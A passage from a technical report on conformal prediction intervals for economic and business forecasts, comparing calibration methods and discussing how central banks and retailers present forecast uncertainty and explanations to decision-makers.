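Conformalized quantile regression keeps the varying width of quantile regression and corrects it with past errors. The analyst fits the lower and upper quantiles on the training data, then gives each outcome in the calibration set a score:

score = the larger of (lower limit − outcome) and (outcome − upper limit)

The score is positive if the outcome fell outside the range and negative if it fell inside. With 19 scores and a 90% interval, the analyst again takes the 18th smallest and moves both limits outwards by that amount. If the raw range is 3.4% to 5.0% and the 18th smallest score is 0.3 percentage points, the corrected range is 3.1% to 5.3%. If that score is −0.2 percentage points, the raw ranges were too wide, so the limits move inwards and the corrected range is 3.6% to 4.8%.

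Romano and colleagues tested their method on simulated data whose variability changed with the input. Its intervals covered 91.1% of outcomes with an average width of 1.99, while those from the ordinary split method covered 91.4% with an average width of 2.91. Their method also produced narrower intervals than competing methods across 11 real datasets.

The correction moves the limits by the same amount in every case. If the raw ranges are right in calm quarters but much too narrow in turbulent ones, the corrected ranges will be too wide in calm quarters and still too narrow in turbulent ones. The guarantee still requires exchangeability.

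A central bank that worries more about high inflation than low may want to control the miss rate on each side of the range separately. Romano and colleagues give a version that calculates one correction for the lower limit and another for the upper. With 19 past cases and a 5% miss rate on each side, each correction is the largest score on that side, so a single badly forecast quarter determines it.

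### Giving recent errors more weight

If recent errors represent the next error better than old ones do, the analyst can give the recent errors more weight. Each past error gets a weight between 0 and 1, and the next error, which is still unknown, gets a weight of 1. The analyst then divides each weight by the sum of all the weights, including the next error's. The half-width is the smallest past error at which the weights of all past errors of that size or smaller add up to at least 90%.

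*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) gives the resulting bound, which comes from work by Barber and colleagues:

coverage ≥ 1 − α − (w<sub>1</sub>d<sub>1</sub> + … + w<sub>n</sub>d<sub>n</sub>)

Here w<sub>i</sub> is the weight on past case i after the division, and d<sub>i</sub> measures, from 0 to 1, how much the distribution of the whole dataset would change if case i and the new case swapped places. If the data are exchangeable, every d<sub>i</sub> is zero. Suppose d<sub>i</sub> is 0.02 for each case in the recent half of a long record and 0.30 for each case in the older half. With equal weights, coverage could fall below the target by up to 16 percentage points. If the recent half gets 90% of the weight, coverage could fall below the target by up to about 5 points.

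Nobody knows the true values of d, so the bound gives a reason for weighting but cannot guarantee the coverage of a published range. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) points out that the bound is also less reassuring for extreme events. A coverage shortfall of 2 percentage points matters little for a 90% range, but it triples the miss rate of a 99% range, from 1% to 3%.

Weighting also reduces the effective amount of data. With 19 past errors and weights that fall by 10% per quarter, the unknown next error has more than 10% of the total weight, so the 90% range has no limits. If the weights fall by 5%, the range has to use the largest of the 19 errors. Oancea notes that such weights also limit the benefit of a longer record. With a 5% decline per period, even an endless record is equivalent to only about 39 equally weighted errors.

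A related method, EnbPI, sets the width of the range from an ensemble's past errors, which makes better use of the ensemble than measuring its spread. The analyst trains perhaps 25 models on random samples of the past data. For each past date, the analyst averages the forecasts of only those models whose samples left that date out, and records the error. As outcomes arrive, new errors replace the oldest. In the simulations by Stocker and colleagues, the method kept its coverage near 90% after the shift but gave the widest ranges on stable series.

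They also report that gradually declining weights restored coverage after the shift. This is hard to explain, because all the errors in the calibration set they describe came from before the shift, so reweighting them could not reveal it.

### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed adjusting the range after every outcome. The method has a working miss rate, which can differ from the stated one:

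new working rate = old working rate + γ × (stated miss rate − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the last outcome fell outside the range and 0 if it fell inside, and γ is the step size. With a stated miss rate of 0.10 and a step of 0.05, one miss lowers the working rate from 0.10 to 0.055, which widens the next range. One hit raises it from 0.10 to 0.105. Nine hits therefore cancel one miss, which is the ratio of hits to misses expected for a 90% range.

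The table applies the rule to the 19 errors above, with the forecast still at 4.2%.

| Recent outcomes | Working rate | Error that sets the range | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.100 | 18th smallest | 3.3% to 5.1% |
| One hit | 0.105 | 18th smallest | 3.3% to 5.1% |
| One miss | 0.055 | 19th smallest | 2.6% to 5.8% |
| Two misses | 0.010 | None is large enough | No limits |

A range without limits is correct under the rule but useless to a policymaker. A smaller step avoids such jumps but reacts more slowly. Gibbs and Candès used a step of 0.005 in their experiments. With that step, two misses would lower the working rate only to 0.091.

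The method needs no assumption about how the data behave, but its guarantee is weaker. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes it as coverage on average over the stream of data. If the stated miss rate and the starting working rate are both 0.10 and the step is 0.05, the observed miss rate after T forecasts is within 19/T of the stated one. The observed rate could therefore be as high as 29% after 100 forecasts and 57.5% after 40, so the guarantee is of little use to a central bank with ten years of quarterly data.

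The method works best with frequent outcomes. Daily stock data provide about 250 outcomes a year, compared with four for a quarterly forecast. Gibbs and Candès applied the method to the daily volatility of 12 stocks and measured coverage over two-year windows. A fixed working rate clearly failed for four of the stocks, including Fannie Mae, the US mortgage company, where it failed during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method did well for all 12.

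### A comparison on 48 economic and financial series

Oancea's August 2026 comparison tests seven conformal methods on 48 series at a stated coverage of 90%. The rolling method uses only recent errors. The fully adaptive method runs several versions of adaptive conformal inference with different step sizes and gives more weight to those that have done well. The strongly adaptive method also keeps starting new versions, so some are unaffected by the period before a break. The control-based method adjusts the width of the range directly, using accumulated misses and their latest change.

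Oancea's own regime-aware method gives more weight to past errors that are recent, that came from similar conditions, or that occurred in the same estimated state of the economy, such as an expansion or a recession. It also adjusts the working miss rate after each outcome. The table gives results for forecasts one period ahead, with ranks averaged over the 48 series.

| Method | Mean coverage | Lowest coverage on any series | Series below 85% | Interval-score rank (1 = best) | Width rank (1 = narrowest) |
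|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split | 78.1% | 52.4% | 30 | 5.56 | 2.06 |
| Rolling | 84.1% | 65.5% | 24 | 5.52 | 3.44 |
| Control-based | 82.5% | 65.5% | 25 | 4.52 | 3.94 |
| Adaptive | 88.4% | 79.5% | 12 | 4.38 | 5.52 |
| Fully adaptive | 88.3% | 80.8% | 12 | 2.73 | 3.92 |
| Strongly adaptive | 86.8% | 75.0% | 20 | 2.19 | 3.52 |
| Regime-aware | 89.0% | 80.7% | 10 | 3.10 | 5.60 |

The regime-aware method had average coverage closest to 90%, but its intervals were among the widest. The strongly adaptive method had the best interval scores, but its coverage was below 85% on 20 series. A user whose costs rise with interval width might prefer the strongly adaptive method, while a statistics office that publishes "90%" on its charts would have trouble defending that choice.

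The evidence from these 48 series is weaker than it looks because 28 of them are inflation rates for the euro area and the 27 EU countries, which all went through the same surge from 2021 to 2023. A method that handled that surge well would look good on more than half the sample. Oancea also used revised data, so the results may overstate how well the methods would perform in real time.

The point model was fitted once, on the earliest block of data, and never updated. A forecaster who refits every quarter would have smaller errors after a break, so the comparison probably overstates how badly the split method would do in practice. The model used gradient boosting and typically had about twice the error of a linear autoregression on the same series. Switching to the more accurate linear model removed about half of the gap in mean coverage between the regime-aware and strongly adaptive methods,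 leaving them at 90.1% and 89.1%, respectively.

Oancea also removed the regime-aware method's parts one at a time. Without the adjustment after each outcome, the average distance from 90% coverage rose from 2.6 to 5.1 percentage points. Without the weights for similar states of the economy, it stayed at 2.6. Most of the method's reliability therefore comes from the adjustment, which plain adaptive conformal inference also uses, with mean coverage only 0.6 points lower. On this evidence, the regime weights make the method more complex with almost no gain in coverage.

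Longer horizons were harder for all the leading methods. At 12 periods ahead, mean coverage was 84.2% for the regime-aware method, 82.2% for the fully adaptive one and 78.6% for the strongly adaptive one. The split and rolling methods now had the best interval scores. Adaptive methods learn from outcomes, which arrive too late at this horizon to help much. The regime-aware method sometimes returned a range without limits, for up to 17% of forecasts on one series. Oancea left these cases out of the average scores, which makes the method look better than it is at long horizons.

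### How well calibrated are pretrained models?

Pretrained time-series models usually produce quantiles, so an institution could publish ranges from them without building its own. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested five such models on six datasets. They measured the average gap between stated and observed frequencies at nine quantiles, from 10% to 90%. A gap of 0.05 at the 10% quantile would mean, for example, that 15% of outcomes fell below it.

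The gap was close to 0.05 or smaller on five of the six datasets, and the pretrained models were generally better calibrated than ARIMA and a neural network trained for each dataset. On the sixth, monthly US patent data, every model was overconfident. It was the only monthly dataset, so it is the closest in frequency to a central bank's data. Adler and colleagues did not test how well the models stay calibrated when the behaviour of a series changes.

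Long forecasts were less reliable when the model produced them in blocks, using its forecasts for one block as input for the next. All the models that worked this way became overconfident, and shorter blocks made the problem worse.

A larger study, *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (November 2026), is less favourable. It covers 14 models on 55 combinations of dataset and frequency. With all horizons pooled, the average gap ranged from 0.048 for the best model to 0.147 for the worst, Sundial, whose 80% intervals contained only 40% of outcomes. Measuring each horizon separately raised the gap by 40% on average, because errors at different horizons had cancelled out in the pooled figure.

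The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Chronos-Bolt, which both studies tested, had a pooled gap of about 0.05 in the later study too. That study adds many more datasets and shows how much pooling can hide.

Analysts can use past outcomes to correct these ranges by relabelling the quantiles. If 10% of past outcomes fell below a model's 6% quantile, the analyst uses that quantile as the new 10% quantile. On daily traffic data from Seattle, this raised the coverage of Chronos-2's 90% intervals from 77% to 91%. Across all models and datasets, relabelling based on the earliest fifth of the forecasts reduced the pooled gap in later forecasts by 37%. Relabelling based on forecasts drawn at random from the whole period reduced it by 67%, but an institution can only use past forecasts, so it should expect the smaller reduction.

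Relabelling applies the same change to every forecast, so it cannot fully correct errors that vary with the predicted level. When one model predicted high air pollution, 27% of outcomes fell below its 10% quantile. Errors in the other direction at low predicted levels hid this problem in the average, and relabelling left most of the pattern in place. An institution should at least relabel each forecast horizon separately and check whether coverage differs between high and low forecasts.

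### Choosing a method

The first step is to update the point model, since a range built around an outdated forecast has to be wide to cover its errors. The errors used to set the range must also come from the same horizon as the forecast, because errors made one month ahead are a poor guide to the uncertainty a year ahead.

After that, the choice depends mainly on how many past errors are available and how soon outcomes arrive. The limits in the table are rough. The advice on regime weights follows Oancea's warning that these weights need at least 100 to 200 observations.

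| Past errors at this horizon | Outcome known before the next forecast | Outcome known many periods later |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 9 | Pool errors from similar series, or use the model's own range and label it as untested | The same |
| 9 to about 100 | Split method, or conformalized quantile regression if width clearly varies; adjust slowly after misses | Split method with the longest relevant record |
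| About 100 to 200 | Adaptive or fully adaptive method | Split method, with a separate check on turbulent periods |
| More than 200 | Fully adaptive method; try regime weights only if they improve coverage in tests | Split or rolling method, whichever scores better in tests |

With the split method, a central bank forecasting inflation a year ahead would use the 37th smallest of 40 quarterly errors, but the guarantee is approximate at best because the forecasts overlap. If the bank has data from an earlier inflation surge, it should include them in the record. It should also state that the range assumes the future will resemble that record.

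The coverage level to state for a range depends on the costs of width and of misses. Suppose each extra point of width costs €1 and each point by which an outcome falls outside the range costs €20. The interval score multiplies the size of a miss by 2/α, where α is the intended miss rate, so the total cost is lowest when 2/α = 20. That gives α = 0.10, or a 90% range. If a miss costs only €8 per point, α is 0.25 and a 75% range is enough. At either level, the method with the lowest interval score is the cheapest to use. An institution that outsiders will judge on its stated coverage should put coverage first and accept some extra width.

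The grocer needs only the 75% quantile of demand, not both ends of a range. Given 19 past signed errors (demand minus forecast), the conformal rule uses the 15th smallest, because 20 × 0.75 = 15. If that error is 13 units and the forecast is 100, the grocer orders 113. If the errors are exchangeable, demand will be at or below the order 75% of the time.

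## Putting explanations and ranges in front of decision-makers

People who act on a forecast usually have other information, such as a second forecast, a supplier's warning or news of a tax change. Whether an attribution or a range improves their decision depends on how they combine it with what they already know. Central banks are among the best-documented cases, and the ECB and the Bank of England have moved in different directions.

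### The ECB's forest as a second opinion

ECB staff have used a quantile regression forest in preparing monetary policy decisions since the end of 2022. Its 60 candidate drivers of inflation cover inflation expectations, cost pressures, economic activity and financial conditions. *Navigating uncertain times with the help of artificial intelligence* (Arce, Klieber and colleagues, 2026) explains that staff use the model to help produce the short-term inflation forecast and to assess the risks around the official projection. Because the forest is only about as accurate as good linear models overall, it works best as a second opinion.

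For the risk assessment, staff compare the projection with the range between the forest's 16th and 84th percentiles, which should contain the outcome 68% of the time. If the projection is near or below the bottom of the range, inflation is likely to exceed it, according to the forest, and staff call this an upside risk. For example, if the range runs from 2.2% to 2.8% and the forecast distribution is a bell curve, a projection of 2.5% has a 50% chance of being too low, and a projection of 2.3% has a 75% chance. These figures hold only if the range is calibrated. If the true standard deviation is 0.45 percentage points instead of the 0.3 implied by the range, the 75% falls to 67%.

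A staff projection may also be low in the forest's range because staff have information that the forest lacks. For example, if a government has announced a cut in the sales tax on restaurant meals, staff can include it in their projection. *Quantile Regression Forests in Central Banking* (Lenza, Moutachaker and Paredes, 2025) points out that the forest cannot use judgement about future events in this way. Staff therefore need to know what is pushing the forest's forecast up before they report an upside risk.

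Attributions help staff investigate a gap between the forest's forecast and the projection. In March 2025 Philip Lane, the ECB's chief economist, showed a chart that divided recent services inflation among wage growth, inflation expectations, producer prices, real activity and other factors. If wage growth accounts for most of the gap, staff can check whether their own wage forecast is too low.

Lenza and colleagues found that the forest's forecasts and the official ones were strongly correlated. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both forecasts probably draw on many of the same indicators and so could miss the same shock.

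### The 2025 record

Arce and colleagues compared the forest's ranges for core inflation in 2025 with the official projections and the outcomes. In the second and fourth quarters, the range lay mostly or entirely above the projection, and inflation was 0.2 percentage points higher than projected. When the projection was closer to the middle of the range, it was also closer to the outcome. The range narrowed as new data arrived during each quarter and still generally contained the outcome.

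This is encouraging, but four quarters are too few to show that the ranges are calibrated. If the true coverage is 68%, as stated, the chance that at least three of four outcomes fall inside the range is 62%. That chance is still 31% if the ranges are much too narrow and cover only 50% of outcomes, and it is 95% if they are much too wide and cover 90%.

The two correct warnings are also weak evidence, because a coin toss would get both right a quarter of the time. Even if the forest's warnings were right 75% of the time in the long run, showing that they beat a coin toss would take about 23 warnings, or more than 11 years at two a year. Adding an earlier evaluation, which covered the fourth quarter of 2022 to the fourth quarter of 2024, brings the record to only 13 quarters.

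The comparison also gives the forest some advantages. Staff issue one projection a quarter but update the forest several times. For the first quarter of 2025, they ran the forest on 17 October, 29 November and 28 January, while the projection used information up to 29 November. The January range therefore reflects two months of news that the projection could not include. The people assessing the forest include those who built it, and they chose which of its forecasts to show. They also did not define in advance how low in the range a projection must be to count as a warning. An outside evaluator could fix these problems by scoring every forecast against a rule chosen beforehand, such as counting a warning whenever the projection is below the forest's 30th percentile.

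### Fan charts at the Bank of England

The Bank of England has published fan charts for about three decades. A fan chart surrounds the central projection with shaded bands that widen with the forecast horizon, and each band has a stated probability. After the inflation surge, the Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, recommended eliminating the charts.

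The Bank first based the bands on its forecast errors since 2004, with less weight on 2020. The Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates, then widened or narrowed the bands and tilted them up or down to reflect its view of the risks. Bernanke considered the first step defensible but found little or no basis in data for the second, and concluded that the adjustments conveyed "a false sense of precision". For example, if past errors have a standard deviation of 1 point, a 90% band extends 1.64 points either side of the projection. If a committee widens the band by 20% because of a war, the band extends 1.97 points either side, but the committee has no evidence for choosing 20% over 10% or 40%.

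The charts also did little to inform the public. Most of the journalists and market participants Bernanke interviewed saw little value in them, and news reports rarely showed them. He proposed publishing the record of past errors, an analysis of recent ones, a description of the risks in words and, where useful, alternative scenarios.

A range can be reliable even when its basis is weak. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK* (Aikman, Bidder and colleagues, 2025) compared the fan charts with outcomes and found them relatively well calibrated for inflation but less so for GDP growth. Quantile regressions did better in some respects, especially for extreme outcomes. The committee's judgement may therefore have harmed the inflation ranges less than the criticism suggests.

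The Bank of England (2024) committed to acting on all 12 of Bernanke's recommendations and conceded that its fan charts had not communicated risks to the public effectively. Dhami, Goldby and colleagues (2025) explain in *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times* that the Bank would still keep the charts "for now", basing them only on past forecast errors. The committee would express its view of the risks in words instead of tilting the bands.

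The Bank has also made more use of scenarios. In April 2026, with energy prices highly uncertain because of the war in Iran, the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) presented three scenarios instead of a central forecast. Taylor said in *Central reservations*, a speech that June, that the only recent precedent was May 2020, at the start of the pandemic. By November the central projection was back, and that month's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) set it beside two scenarios, one with higher energy prices and stronger knock-on effects on wages and prices, and one with weaker demand.

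Scenarios explain how events might unfold, which a fan chart cannot do, but nobody can check their calibration. In the least inflationary of the April scenarios, inflation peaked at a little over 3.5% at the end of 2026 (Reuters, 2026). By November the Bank expected inflation of about 5% by the middle of 2027. That scenario now looks too low, but it does not count as a forecasting error because the Bank gave it no probability. In *Making scenarios add up*, Bank staff Brignone, Goel and colleagues (2026) describe a partial remedy, a set of statistical tools for checking whether a group of scenarios captures the main risks.

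The Bank's October 2025 compromise seems better than dropping the charts. Anyone can test a range based only on past errors, and a company that needs a particular quantile of inflation can read it from the range but not from a set of scenarios. The charts still need a better way to reach the public. *Beyond the numbers* (Kourentzes and Fildes, 2026) treats how central banks communicate uncertainty as a subject for further research.

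### Ordering stock from a wrong quantile

In business, a badly calibrated quantile can affect every order. Suppose running out costs a grocer three times as much per unit as overstocking, so the grocer orders the 75% quantile of weekly demand, which the model estimates at 113 units. If 113 is really the 60% quantile, the product runs out in 40% of weeks instead of 25%, or about 21 weeks a year instead of 13.

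If the cause is that demand averages about 108 units instead of 100, the best order is 122. Ordering 113 instead raises the average weekly cost of waste and missed sales from €25.40 to €27.90. That is about 10% more per product, or roughly €127,000 a year for 1,000 products. The increase is modest because costs change slowly near the best order, but the calculation leaves out customers who find the shelf empty and start shopping elsewhere.

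The grocer cannot identify the cause from the number of stock-outs alone. The same 40% rate would occur if demand averaged 100 units, as forecast, but had a standard deviation of 53 instead of 20. The best order would then be 136. The grocer can distinguish a wrong average from a wrong spread by checking how often demand falls below the model's 25% quantile, which is about 87 units. This would happen in about 14% of weeks if the average is wrong and about 40% if the spread is wrong.

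Stock-outs also hide demand. If the shop sells all 113 units, nobody knows whether customers wanted 114 or 150. A developer who treats sales as demand will refit the model on figures that are too low, which lowers the next orders and causes more stock-outs. The shop should mark every week it runs out, so that the developer treats those sales as the minimum demand. The shop can still count how often demand exceeded the order without knowing by how much.

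### Do explanations and ranges improve decisions?

Recent experiments give little sign that explanations help people notice when a forecast is wrong, which would be a good reason to show them. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested written explanations of weekly electricity forecasts for a household near Paris. A gradient-boosting model made the forecasts, SHAP provided the attributions, and two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, turned the attributions into short texts. The same two language models acted as the readers, making 2,730 judgements about 60 weeks in five experiments.

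In the first experiment, the readers estimated whether the forecast's error was below 5%, between 5% and 15%, between 15% and 30%, or larger.

| Information shown | Correct answers | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast and input data | 35.8% | 3.33 |
| With SHAP values | 38.3% | 3.41 |
| With the model's accuracy figures | 39.2% | 3.50 |
| With both | 41.7% | 3.81 |
| With both and a written explanation | 39.2% | 3.92 |

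The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. Errors were between 5% and 15% in 29 of the 60 weeks, so a reader who always chose that range would have been right 48% of the time, more often than any group. Confidence rose clearly when readers had both the SHAP values and the accuracy figures, but adding the written explanation did not raise it significantly further.

Explanations did not improve accuracy in the other four experiments either. A control test indicated that extra text raised readers' confidence whatever it contained. When the inputs were unlike the training data, readers with an explanation were worse at flagging unreliable forecasts, which could lead to bad decisions. But the readers were older language models, which Lukassen and colleagues used as stand-ins for people without testing whether people respond the same way.

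An experiment with people gives similar results. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that participants answered 37.0% of difficult questions correctly on their own, 49.8% after seeing an AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence rose over the three stages. The published statistics imply only about 27 participants. Each person saw the explanation after the AI's answer, so the experiment tested whether explanations change people's minds, and the result might differ if they saw both at once.

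Passing technical tests may not make an explanation more useful. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) covers 3,735 cases in which people worked with Shapley explanations. Standard quality measures poorly predicted how clear people found an explanation or how confident they felt. Institutions therefore have to test usefulness separately from faithfulness.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes the evidence from user studies as mixed and notes that explanations can sometimes reduce overreliance and improve decisions. Few studies have tested whether people understand a model better when its explanation is more correct.

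Even less is known about how people use ranges. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that researchers lack a deep understanding of how people use conformal prediction to make decisions, and warns against choosing a coverage level for people in general based on one experiment, because the best level may depend on the decision. When the costs are known, the system can avoid this problem by calculating the decision itself. The grocer's buyer needs to see "order 113, with a 25% chance of running out", but not the 90% interval.

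A retailer can also run its own experiment by randomly assigning products to two groups, showing buyers an explanation for one group only, and comparing the costs of waste and missed sales. In the grocer's example, weekly costs per product have a standard deviation of about €20. With 500 products in each group, eight weeks would give an 80% chance of detecting a 5% difference in cost, if results for different products were independent. Buyers who handle products in both groups may carry over what they learn. Randomly assigning buyers instead would reduce this problem but need a longer trial.

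Central bank staff can instead record their recommendations before and after seeing the model's output. After several years, they could check whether the changes brought their forecasts closer to the outcomes. An explanation may also be useful if it helps staff find faults or account for a decision in public, but neither experiment measured those benefits.

### A one-page forecast record

Decision-makers need the main results of this testing in a form they can read before a meeting. The example below applies to the toy inflation formula, and its track record is invented.

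| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Forecast of next quarter's inflation for the interest-rate decision; model version 3; data up to 30 September |
| Forecast | 4.2%, with a 90% range from 3.3% to 5.1% |
| Coverage to date | 17 of 20 outcomes inside the 90% ranges; all three misses above |
| Known limits | No past cases of high wage growth with normal energy prices; excludes announced tax changes; contributions are not causal effects |
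| Benchmark result | RMSE 7% below the best linear model's over 40 quarters; test statistic 1.1, so the gain may be chance |
| Grouped attributions | Measured from 2% in normal conditions: wages +1.3 points (0.7 to 1.8 across retrained models), energy +0.9 (0.4 to 1.5) |
| Sensitivities | One more point of wage growth: +0.8; one more point on the energy index: +0.4; both together: +1.3 |
| Staff adjustment | Lowered to 4.0% for an announced tax cut |

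Coverage and limits come before the attributions because explanations can raise confidence without improving accuracy. In the example, all three outcomes outside the range were above it, so the committee should watch for ranges that are too low.

Keeping the model's forecast separate from the staff adjustment lets a later reviewer score both. If the adjusted forecasts are no more accurate over several years, staff should adjust less. The same applies when a committee widens or tilts a range. Someone may also need the model version and data date to reproduce the forecast. Chapman, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Non-traditional Data and AI into Central Banking*, warn that past results are hard to replicate when an AI tool's training data keep changing.

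The Bank of England now publishes a much fuller account of its past forecasting performance. Its *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) tests a decade of forecasts for accuracy, bias and efficient use of information, using only the data available at the time. None of the alternatives, which included simple statistical models and a survey of outside forecasters, would have done better. The tests also revealed weaknesses, such as unemployment forecasts that had been too high since 2015. All three tests assess only the central forecast, so a ministry that copied them would still have to measure how often outcomes fall within its ranges.

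The same evaluation shows why a record should list the assumptions behind a forecast. UK inflation peaked at 11.1% in late 2022, more than 8 percentage points above the Bank's forecasts from mid-2021. Staff estimate that later rises in energy prices account for about half of that error. If the record includes the assumed path of energy prices, a reviewer can rerun the model with the actual path and see how much of the error remains.

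### Triggers for review

A forecast record goes out of date, so staff need rules for when to investigate the model and when to stop using it. The limits below are judgements, except the coverage limits, which follow the Basel Committee's method for setting zones.

| What to monitor | Investigate | Suspend use for decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the last 20 non-overlapping 90% ranges | 4 misses | 8 misses |
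| Attributions for a fixed set of past cases after each refit | A main group's average contribution moves outside its earlier range | A main group's average contribution changes sign without explanation |
| Inputs | Any input, or combination of inputs, unlike the training data | The forecast changes materially when staff replace that input with the nearest value in the training data |

The coverage rule is slow for quarterly forecasts, because collecting 20 of them takes five years. A correct model misses four or more times in about 13% of such records, and a model with true coverage of 80% does so in 59%. Checking every quarter raises the false-alarm rate above 13%, so four misses should lead to an investigation, not an automatic rebuild.

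A grocer can detect a faulty model sooner. For one product ordered weekly for a year at the 75% quantile, the same method sets the first limit at 18 stock-outs. If the weeks are independent, stock-outs reach that limit about 8% of the time with a correct model, and just over 80% of the time with a model whose stated 75% quantile is actually the 60% quantile. Pooling products can reveal the problem within weeks, although a heatwave could empty many shelves at once and look like a fault in the model.

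Attributions should change when the economy does. If energy prices double, a larger contribution from energy is no cause for concern. To isolate changes in the model, staff can use the old and new versions to explain forecasts for the same 20 past quarters. Suppose the average contribution of wages falls from 1.3 points to 0.4, below the range of 0.7 to 1.8 found by retraining the old model. The developer should then find out whether new data changed the relationship or the model switched from wages to a correlated input.

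The input check is the only one that can give a warning before the decision. Staff can put all inputs on a common scale and measure the distance from the current case to the most similar past one. This can catch new combinations, such as high wage growth with normal energy prices, that comparing each input with its past minimum and maximum would miss. If the distance is larger than it was for 99% of past cases, the software should flag the forecast. The warning should appear above the explanation, because readers in the electricity experiments were worse at noticing unusual inputs when they had an explanation.

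The record should also name the forecast that will replace a suspended model. For the coverage and attribution triggers, the linear benchmark is the obvious choice if its own track record is sound. Unusual inputs are harder, because the linear model was not fitted to such inputs either. A central bank facing an unprecedented energy price could use joint scenarios until it has relevant outcomes, and a grocer launching a new kind of promotion could start with a few stores.
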